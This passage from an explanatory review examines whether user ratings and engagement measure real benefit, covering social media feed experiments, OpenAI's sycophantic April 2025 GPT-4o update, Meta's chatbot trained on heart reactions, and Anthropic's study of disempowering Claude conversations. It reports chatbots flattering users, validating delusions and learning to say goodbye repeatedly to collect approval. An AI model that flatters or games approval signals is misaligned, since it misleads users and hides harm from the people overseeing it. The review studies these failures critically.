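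This study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded four people for not having one, and their final sample was 20. They also defined the gap broadly, counting anyone who engaged with low-quality news and then gave that kind of post one coin or none. An even split would give each post only 1.25 coins, so a person who taps on some gossip and then spends one coin on it isn't obviously inconsistent.

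The interviews are more informative. Each participant arranged a feed from a set of 15 posts for one of three fictional people (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative). These feeds had more trustworthy sources near the top than a feed ranked by engagement did, and they had a similar mix of political views. Kim and colleagues conclude that ranking by stated preference does not necessarily produce echo chambers.

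The disagreement with the Twitter audit may come from a difference in what the studies asked. Milli's participants said what they wanted to see themselves, while Kim's decided what someone else ought to see. People may recommend a balanced mix of news to an 18-year-old without wanting one themselves.

### Heavy use and well-being

People may keep using their feeds even if they get little from them. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These people spent more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarized, and their well-being improved. After the experiment they used Facebook less and valued it less, which suggests that people had been overestimating its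 value to them.

Leaving Facebook improved well-being only slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations. A person who left had about a 53 percent chance of reporting higher well-being than a person who stayed, compared with 50 percent if leaving had no effect. People who left also knew less about the news, which counts against leaving. A later deactivation experiment, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, found the same trade-off.

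Leaving a site altogether is a crude measure, because people may value most of their time there and regret the rest. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment to estimate how much of their use people regret. About 2,000 American adults installed a program that tracked their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some were given a feature that let them set daily limits for each app, starting the next day. Of these, 89 percent did so without being paid, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks.

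The researchers also paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants reduced their use by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which is evidence of habit. Using both results in an economic model, the researchers estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, caused 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day.

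The effect varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of people and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. A platform that measured satisfaction by time spent would treat the second group as its most satisfied users.

By the same estimate, people would have chosen more than two thirds of their use in advance. People can also overuse something and still be better off for having it. In the potato-chip model, a user can overeat and still gain a little from the visit. The researchers put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. The experiment predates the spread of short-video feeds, which may have made overuse worse. But the surveys guided people through setting their limits, and fewer would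 probably have set them on their own.

Standard estimates of a platform's worth are also flawed because they assume everyone else keeps using it. Suppose a student would want $50 to give up Instagram for a month while her friends stayed on it, but would pay $10 for all of them, herself included, to be off it that month. The usual method would count Instagram as a $50 benefit to her, even though she is $10 worse off than if none of them used it.

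In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues report experiments with college students that involved real incentives. Large shares of active TikTok and Instagram users would have preferred the platform they used not to exist. Both platforms benefited students by the standard measure, but left them worse off when the researchers included the harm of being left out. Students may be unusually afraid of missing out, so the result may not hold for older users.

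This problem affects satisfaction surveys as well as engagement metrics. A student might sincerely give every post five stars and still wish the platform didn't exist.

### The 2020 election experiments

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched off engagement ranking for consenting Facebook and Instagram users to test whether it was doing serious political damage. Meta could reject study designs only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published.

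*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which some users got chronological feeds for three months. People with the usual feed spent 73 percent more time on the platform than the average American user, and people with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The chronological feed therefore cut use by about a fifth, but it didn't measurably change polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

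The chronological feed wasn't clearly better to read, either. Uncivil posts fell from about 3.2 percent of the Facebook feed to 1.8 percent, but posts from untrustworthy sources rose from about 2.6 percent to 4.4 percent. Facebook's algorithm had evidently been limiting untrustworthy sources even as it showed more uncivil posts. A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes.

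These large, careful experiments make it hard to argue that a few months of engagement ranking noticeably polarizes people who are used to it. They don't contradict the Twitter audit, which asked for people's reactions to single tweets, since those reactions may have faded within hours. Both could also miss slower effects. Gentzkow made a similar point about a separate study in which people left Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election. He told SIEPR, for *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*, that the platforms might still contribute to polarization in other ways over time.

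An experiment on X suggests one reason switching an algorithm off may do so little. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was off.

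People who already used the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Still, the experiment shows why finding no effect from switching an algorithm off doesn't prove that the algorithm never had one. The algorithm got people to use X more, but Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in users' well-being or life satisfaction in either direction.

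### Answers that sound good

Economists often trust what people do over what they say, because people can state a preference without acting on it. A person can ask a researcher for more science and less gossip, then read gossip. If that explains the gap between what people say they want and what they engage with, ranking by stated preference would produce a feed that people admire but don't read, just as Netflix customers gave five stars to documentaries they didn't watch.

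This objection applies most strongly to the study of young adults. Participants knew that researchers were watching them hand out coins, and someone who wanted to look good would give them to reputable news sources. Kim and colleagues used fictional people in the interviews partly to reduce this pressure, but participants can also try to make a fictional 18-year-old look responsible.

The Twitter answers are harder to dismiss. People trying to impress a researcher would claim to welcome opposing views and to dislike all hostility, but Milli and colleagues' participants rejected tweets from the other political side and kept tweets attacking it. This echo-chamber effect is a drawback of ranking by stated preference, but the choices also suggest that participants were answering honestly.

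Agan and colleagues found that on Facebook, ranking by stated preference rather than engagement reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own party may be a more deliberate preference than favouring one's own race. People may also be equally biased in both cases but embarrassed to admit only the racial bias.

People's stated values also predict some of their behaviour. In the study of X, stated values matched the accounts people followed and the posts they liked and reposted. Following and reposting are public, so people might do those for appearances too, but X had hidden likes from everyone except a post's author since June 2024, and likes still matched stated values. Economists who want evidence from behaviour have to decide which behaviour to trust, because likes and replies suggest different preferences.

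Willingness to pay is a stricter test of what people say they want. People in the screen-time experiment who said they wanted to use their phones less set limits that blocked their own apps, and were willing to pay for those limits. This is hard to explain as an attempt to sound good, though it doesn't prove that every complaint about social media is sincere.

A feed based on people's sincere answers can still fail to give them what they want. Two of the 20 young adults wanted to build educational, trustworthy feeds but knew too little about American politics and news outlets to tell which sources were reliable. They ended up choosing much the same attention-grabbing posts that an engagement algorithm would have picked.

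## Records from deployed chatbots

Outside researchers could audit Twitter's feed because a browser extension can copy what a user sees. Chatbot conversations are private, so most evidence about ratings in ordinary use comes from the companies that run the chatbots. Their records have advantages over the experiments because the users bring real problems of their own and, in two cases, the company trained a model on its users' approval and then deployed it.

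### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users to a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged rash decisions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

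OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

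OpenAI did not give the weights, but an invented example shows how a small change in them could matter. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a candid one on the main signal and 2 points higher on the thumbs signal. The flattering answer is 0.4 points behind overall if the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.3, but 0.2 points ahead if the weight is 0.6. If the two answers start out equally likely and the drift penalty has a strength of 0.1, training to the optimum would produce the flattering answer 2 percent of the time at a weight of 0.3 and 88 percent of the time at 0.6.

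OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model generally did well on offline tests, in which it answers prepared questions. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use with those of other users. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, add details from current and former employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. Users preferred the responses of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. This process resembles the earlier example of a company that picks the best-rated of ten versions, except that OpenAI had also trained HH partly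 on ratings. An A/B test based on approval and use can't catch a model that has learned to please people too much, because such a model scores well.

Members of a team responsible for ChatGPT's tone noticed a problem by talking to the model. They said that HH felt off and was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but its release checks did not test for it. The company relied on the numbers instead of the testers' impressions.

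ChatGPT's most vocal users complained immediately after the release. One of them mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. These complaints don't show that most users disliked HH, and OpenAI published no ratings from that weekend. In the three-week experiment, people kept rating affirming chatbots highly across sessions, so many users may have been happy with HH too. If so, the A/B test measured satisfaction correctly, and OpenAI was right to decide against its result.

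The evidence that the thumbs signal contributed to the shift is strong but circumstantial. OpenAI said the signal had probably amplified the shift, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its teams blamed the shift on giving too much weight to conversations that users had liked. But the company published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, including the March version that OpenAI restored. The April changes therefore seem to have worsened an existing problem.

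OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight on hands-on testing, an early trial for volunteers and fuller announcements of changes. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not promise in either statement to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the later one, it defended them as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, though this reasoning supports training on complaints more than training on praise.

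### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less, and removed the old model for most people. Within hours, users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company let paying subscribers choose GPT-4o again. It permanently removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6 percent did both. One person called the model a partner in their creative business. Others objected mainly to losing the choice, whatever they thought of GPT-5. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, used a language model to classify 61,846 posts from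 August 2025 to March 2026 and found a similar mixture of attachment, doubts about the replacement and anger at how OpenAI had made the decision.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the campaign as grief over a lost attachment, not a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. That interpretation is too sweeping, given the posts about work. Grief is also evidence that people valued the model, whether or not its replacement was more capable.

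How many people felt this way is unclear. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts. When OpenAI (2026) announced the final withdrawal, it said 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so this could have been several hundred thousand people. The percentage also understates the model's appeal, because people without a subscription couldn't choose it.

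Many of these users had talked to GPT-4o for months and had tried its successor, so their opinion deserves more weight than a thumbs-up given seconds after an answer. Judged by that later opinion, the model had served them well. But people can also miss something that was doing them little good. In the month-long experiment with relationship-seeking assistants, people's enjoyment faded while signs of wanting to return persisted.

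Some users had much worse outcomes than fading enjoyment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. We can't tell from a collection of cases how often the chatbot caused or worsened a crisis. But a company can't rely on average ratings to detect such harm, because 50 people would make no visible difference to an average over hundreds of millions.

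Users also disagree about flattery itself. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some people were irritated by praise at the start of every technical answer. Others, especially those dealing with trauma or isolation, sought out an affirming chatbot for emotional support. Several users detected the flattery by testing the chatbot on things they already knew. One deliberately proposed weak business ideas and found that the chatbot supported them all, a test that only works for someone who already knows the ideas are weak.

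OpenAI later let users choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as candid or friendly. This respects users' authority over their own conversations without training the model everyone uses on their approval. But the commercial pressure remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

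### Training on hearts

Meta published a more detailed record than OpenAI, with figures for both the training and the result. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to get Love reactions, the hearts that Meta AI users can attach to the chatbot's replies. They argued that paid annotators following guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities.

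They chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. Among new users, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8 percent higher odds of being active in the second week, after adjusting for first-day usage. If 30 percent of users normally stayed, 8 percent higher odds would mean that 31.6 percent did. The same rise was associated with 5 percent higher odds for thumbs-up and 7 percent lower odds for thumbs-down.

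About 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages received a heart. Han and colleagues assembled a million training examples, raising the share with hearts to 10 percent, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, so the training data did not distinguish delighted users who pressed nothing from annoyed ones.

Given one reply with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the first higher about 85 percent of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a 0.95 correlation with changes in how often users gave hearts. As with the usability tests, averaging cancels much of the noise in individual reactions. But the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized appropriate refusals.

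Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, as judged by a reward model trained on annotators' choices, and 0.3 on safety, but they differed in the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million messages from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
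| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to prompts designed to provoke them | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger gain in hearts is well established, but the smaller one could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to 19 percent. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent even though one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

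Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4 and 16 percent. These percentages have no clear meaning, because only differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful. A difference of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the version without hearts roughly 56 percent of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52 percent. Han and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that the models maintained helpfulness and safety while achieving the gain of up to 28 percent, which their own results contradict.

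The models trained on hearts became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their replies did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. When the most heavily trained model received gibberish, it sometimes said goodbye, then said it again after each later message. In another example, a high-scoring reply to a user's greeting thanked them for the chat and wished them a wonderful day.

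The model had learned this from users' habits. People often give a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. But goodbyes probably explain little of the 28 percent gain. If an extra 2 percent of replies contained "bye" and each was twice as likely to get a heart, hearts would rise by only about 2 percent. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone.

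Both heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Some users would welcome this, and people in Noshin and colleagues' study complained about replies that always ended with an offer to do more. But a question may be more useful than encouragement to someone who has just said they're having a bad day. The drop in questions also contrasts with the effect of Chai's training on conversation length, which kept people talking. Training on a sign of satisfaction can therefore produce very different behaviour from training on engagement, without the company in either case knowing whether its users are better off.

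The paper reports reactions in the live test, but not whether anyone solved a problem, felt better the next day or came back the next week. The earlier link with retention can't replace those measurements. If hearts per message caused people to stay, and the effect were the same at every level, the increase from 0.1 to 0.128 percent would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02 percent.

### Conversations that users liked and later regretted

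In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 by their disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

In severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives and government agents were stalking them, called a partner toxic and told the user to leave, or wrote dozens of romantic messages that the user seemed to send word for word. Sharma and colleagues refer to potential because a transcript rarely shows what happened next, and someone who asks for help with a difficult message may be happy to have sent it.

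Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 daily. The other two forms were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development, which accounted for about 40 percent of use.

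These estimates come from imperfect classifiers. The main classifier's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe, so rating a moderate case as severe would still count as a match. The first stage of screening also missed about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm had a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

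This comparison is less direct than the one in the laboratory experiments, where people rated agreeable and critical assistants. These users saw no alternative reply, and many of the thumbs-down in the average may be for basic failures such as broken code. The pattern was much the same in every subject area, so the mix of topics alone can't explain it. But even within a subject, the comparison may be between a confident answer about someone's marriage and a useless one, and a more careful answer might have pleased the user just as much.

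When the transcript contained signs that the harm had actually occurred, users who had adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average, but those whose actions or value judgements had gone against their own values gave substantially fewer. In the December sample, some people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then come back to say that it wasn't really them or that they should have trusted their intuition.

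Thumbs ratings can therefore record a bad outcome if the user recognizes it and returns to the same conversation. People who regret a message may never come back, and people who believe in an imaginary plot don't know that anything has gone wrong. Some of them thanked Claude for helping them see it. If a company waited longer before asking for ratings, it would hear from more of the people who regret a message, but it would still get praise from those who believe in a plot.

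Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favor such replies, as users appeared to. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and used a reward model trained on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among them. Choosing from more answers did not substantially change how often the chosen answer was disempowering.

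A selector that always avoided disempowering answers when it could would nearly eliminate them. If half the answers were disempowering, a random batch of eight would consist entirely of them only 0.4 percent of the time, and the selector could pick a better answer from any other batch. The reward model didn't avoid them so consistently, but it didn't favor them either, as selection based on thumbs data might have. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the answers was inconsistent, sometimes changing its grades because of a phrase such as "you know best". The test is still useful evidence that training on human judgements doesn't have to reproduce the preferences in users' thumbs-up ratings.

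### Public voting on Arena

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, is the largest public record of people's preferences between models. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the votes into scores, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of the time.

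The formula adjusts for the strength of opponents, so a model that wins half its contests against strong rivals can outrank one that usually beats weak ones. It also assumes that preferences are consistent. If voters prefer model A to B and B to C, the formula predicts that they will prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared A with C.

Votes reflect an answer's style as well as its content. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can become too specialized in the formats and subjects that are popular on the site. To correct for style, Arena's operators added the length of answers and their use of headings, lists and bold type to the formula in 2024. The formula estimates how much an answer gains from its length and formatting, and subtracts that gain. This adjustment can't remove the effect of qualities that are harder to count, such as charm, and it may remove some real merit,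 because a longer answer can be more thorough.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick showed how much a model could gain by being optimized for voters' preferences. In April 2025 the new model reached second place on Arena, but users who tried the public version found it disappointing. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta had entered a slightly different version, optimized for conversation. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that this version was customized for human preference. Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests, changed its rules and added the public version, which ranked far lower.

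Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that the problem went beyond one model. They found that Meta had tested 27 versions privately on the site before the Llama 4 release. A company could test many versions, publish the best and keep the other scores secret. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site, and they disclosed this.

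They tested the effect by secretly entering two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. In their simulation, testing many versions could raise the best score by 50 to 100 points.

Arena replied that the simulation's result depended on how much the researchers had assumed the versions would vary. It estimated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each would inflate a score by about 11 points, and that this inflation would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. It also pointed out that the two identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error.

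Arena's estimate is plausible. With 3,000 votes in evenly matched contests, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high on average, which is worth an extra 2 percent of votes. New votes after release would correct this, because the earlier luck would not carry over. The 17-point difference between the identical copies is also unsurprising, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

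But new votes correct only the part of a model's lead that came from luck. If a company tests 27 versions that really differ, the winner may be the one that voters like best, and it will keep its lead however many people vote. Arena described this as helping companies find their best models, which is true to the extent that voters prefer better answers. Maverick's case suggests that a model can also rise in the rankings by being more pleasant to talk to. Willison thought Arena's first reply missed the main point, that secret testing encourages companies to tune their models to the site.

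Companies can also train on the site's data. When Singh and colleagues added this data to a model's training, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. The objection is fair, but it doesn't settle how much human voters would reward such training.

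Votes still contain information about quality. In the repeated experiment on misleading answers, a reward model built from Arena votes made a model much more accurate. A high Arena ranking is decent evidence that a model is good, but weak evidence that it is better than a model that scores a few points lower.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, adopts some of the critics' recommendations. Only publicly available models can stay on the leaderboard, and a score based on pre-release votes remains preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The site also publishes a list of retired models. Companies may still test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw any they don't like, although Singh and colleagues had wanted every score published. Arena also still shares conversations from these tests with the companies. Releasebot's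 *Arena AI Release Notes* shows that leading developers' newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, joined the leaderboard in November 2026.

### The people who don't press anything

Meta's 28 percent gain may have come from pleasing more readers, or from prompting more of them to press the heart without pleasing any more than before, as with the flattering answer in the earlier example of thumbs ratings. Han and colleagues' live test can't distinguish these explanations because it counted only presses. The repeated goodbyes suggest that the second explains at least part of the gain, since those replies prompted people to press the heart, as they usually do at the end of a chat.

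Random assignment makes the groups of users alike, but it doesn't solve this problem because each model still influences which of its users respond. On Arena, everyone whose vote counts has compared two answers, so a warm answer can't gain just by making people more likely to respond. But the voters are volunteers who enjoy comparing chatbots, often with requests they made up for the purpose, and they may care less about the answer than someone who needs it.

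The people who give feedback also change over time. In Sharma and colleagues' thumbs data, the share of conversations with disempowerment potential rose during 2025, most sharply around June, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or vulnerable people may have become a larger share of those who rate. Complaints about basic mistakes may also have become rarer as models improved, leaving troubling conversations as a larger share of the data. Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations. A company that trains on such data year after year could therefore be optimizing for a different group of users without knowing it.

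Outsiders can check little of this. Meta removed the numbers from its chart of predicted and actual reactions, and OpenAI described its A/B results without giving figures. Anthropic published its classification prompts, so other companies can run the same analysis, but the conversations remain private. OpenAI explained its use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data only after a public embarrassment. If a company trained on such data and nobody complained, outsiders would probably never learn whether the training had helped or harmed its users.

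## Other signals and how they have held up

A company that doubts its users' thumbs-up can ask them a different question, wait longer before asking, watch what they do later or check the answer itself. These are surrogate measures too, and three tests help to show which of them deserve more trust:

- Does the signal predict some outcome other than the one it came from?
- Does it keep doing so once a company ranks or trains by it?
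- Has anyone outside the company confirmed the result?

The makers of the office questionnaires compared satisfaction only with other opinions, so they never really tested whether it predicted anything else. A signal that predicts well can also stop doing so once someone tries to raise it. For example, a full dining room is a fair sign of good cooking, but less so if the owner gives away free wine. Outside confirmation matters because companies choose which of their experiments to publish.

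### Engagement and quality over the years

The best evidence on feeds concerns retention. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a day-long workshop where 18 people from seven major platforms, three universities and a research institute discussed 20 propositions about ranking. Because the discussion was off the record, the paper lists public evidence for each proposition, much of it from internal Facebook documents leaked in 2021.

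The participants agreed that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people using a feed. Several platforms had kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent much less time on the platform and returned less often. The effect can take a while to appear. In one Facebook experiment, time spent had fallen by only 3 percent after ten days but was still falling. Twitter users who had been in such a group since 2016 saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day than others. The academics who worked with Meta in 2020 also found that people used chronological feeds less. All these comparisons slightly overstate the effect of ranking by engagement, because the normal feeds also used other signals, including measures of quality.

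A quality measure scores a post regardless of who will see it, for example on how likely it is to be clickbait. Facebook removed many of these measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, the group was more active by most metrics and saw about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, it was less active than other users. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it demoted videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

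Cunningham and colleagues say that experiments to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks. A company that decided that quickly would have got both cases wrong. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a platform may run thousands of short tests a year but usually none longer than a quarter. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee who helped to write the review, told Justin Hendrix in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (2024) that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept harm to their current metrics for a benefit two years away.

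Quality measures therefore seem to predict retention and to remain reliable when companies rank by them, although most of the evidence comes from the companies' own records. Somebody still has to define quality, as Google does in the guidelines of about 200 pages that its paid raters follow. A viewer who loves tabloid videos might disagree with a company's definition, and a rise in average retention doesn't show that ranking by quality was good for that viewer.

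### Retention: interests or habit

Jonathan Stray, another of the review's writers, gave Hendrix the main argument for retention, which is that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. This is a better argument than the one for clicks because several months is long enough for people to notice that a product is wasting their time.

*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes retention as an increasingly critical metric that reflects many interactions over time. This makes it hard to train on. If someone sees 200 posts between Monday and Friday and comes back on Saturday, the company can't easily tell which posts brought them back.

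Pinterest, where people collect pictures and ideas, narrowed the problem by linking each return to a particular saved item. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) says that going back to saved content arguably indicates satisfaction. For example, someone who saves a plan for a bookshelf and reopens it on Saturday is probably building one. Pinterest used this signal to rank related items on a part of its service with more than 500 million users, and the paper reports that the number of active users rose by 0.1 percent. This result confirms that the signal can raise retention, but it doesn't show whether more people carried out the plans they saved.

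The evidence against retention comes from the experiments with social media users, which found that people overuse platforms and that many students use ones they wish did not exist. In the potato-chip model, a user whose net benefit has fallen from 5 to 1 still opens the app. So retention is decent evidence that people don't think they would be better off leaving, given their habits and where their friends are, but poor evidence of how much they benefit.

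Retention can also fall when a product succeeds. The dating app Hinge advertises itself as "designed to be deleted". Suppose 100 people join each of two versions of a dating app. Within three months, the first version finds partners for 30 people and 20 others give up, leaving 50 users. The second finds partners for only 10 and 20 others give up, leaving 70. The second version has better retention even though it helped a third as many people. A chatbot could likewise lose a user by settling their tax problem so thoroughly that they have no reason to come back.

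### Better questions about single posts

An item-level survey is a short question about one post or video, such as whether it was worth the user's time. Companies ask randomly chosen users, so the answers are less skewed than thumbs ratings, which come only from people who choose to press the button. Users can still skip the question, but the company knows whom it asked and can adjust for the types of people who rarely reply.

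Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys in ranking, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the practice as far from pervasive, partly because answers are noisy and frequent questions annoy people. Companies usually train a model to predict how users who weren't surveyed would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means its model explained only about 4 percent of the variation. A company can still use such weak predictions to adjust the ranking slightly, because it makes many millions of them and the errors partly cancel out.

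The wording of survey questions makes a large difference to the answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that people answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. On a five-point scale people mostly choose 4 or 5, so YouTube once offered options that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the match isn't independent support for either measure.

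In 2024 several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this. In an earlier 15-day test, Facebook found that ranking political posts partly by predictions of whether users would call them "worth your time" cut views of misinformation by 12 percent.

In January 2026 Meta described a model for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, trained on users' answers to the survey question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users agreed with 63.2 percent of the matches the model identified, compared with 48.3 percent for the company's older rules. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose 5.4 percent, low ratings fell 6.84 percent, total engagement rose 5.2 percent and violations of the platform's content rules fell 0.34 percent.

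The survey ratings are the weakest part of this evidence, because Meta trained the model to raise them. The increase in engagement and the drop in violations are separate from these ratings. Meta also says retention improved but gives no figure.

In the other work, *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked users after a video how likely they were to come back to the platform for similar posts. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, and similar numbers for the interest-match and worth-your-time questions. They then tested whether the answers to each question helped predict who would come back the next day.

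| Information in the model | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|
| Past behaviour and other records | 78.0% |
| The same, plus "worth your time" | 78.0% |
| The same, plus interest match | 78.2% |
| The same, plus intention to return | 83.0% |

Oddly, the interest-match question added nothing significant here, although Meta credits a model trained on the same question with better retention. Both results could be right. Whether people return tomorrow depends mostly on their routines, so their opinion of one video may be a poor predictor of who will return. A feed of better-matched videos may still bring slightly more people back.

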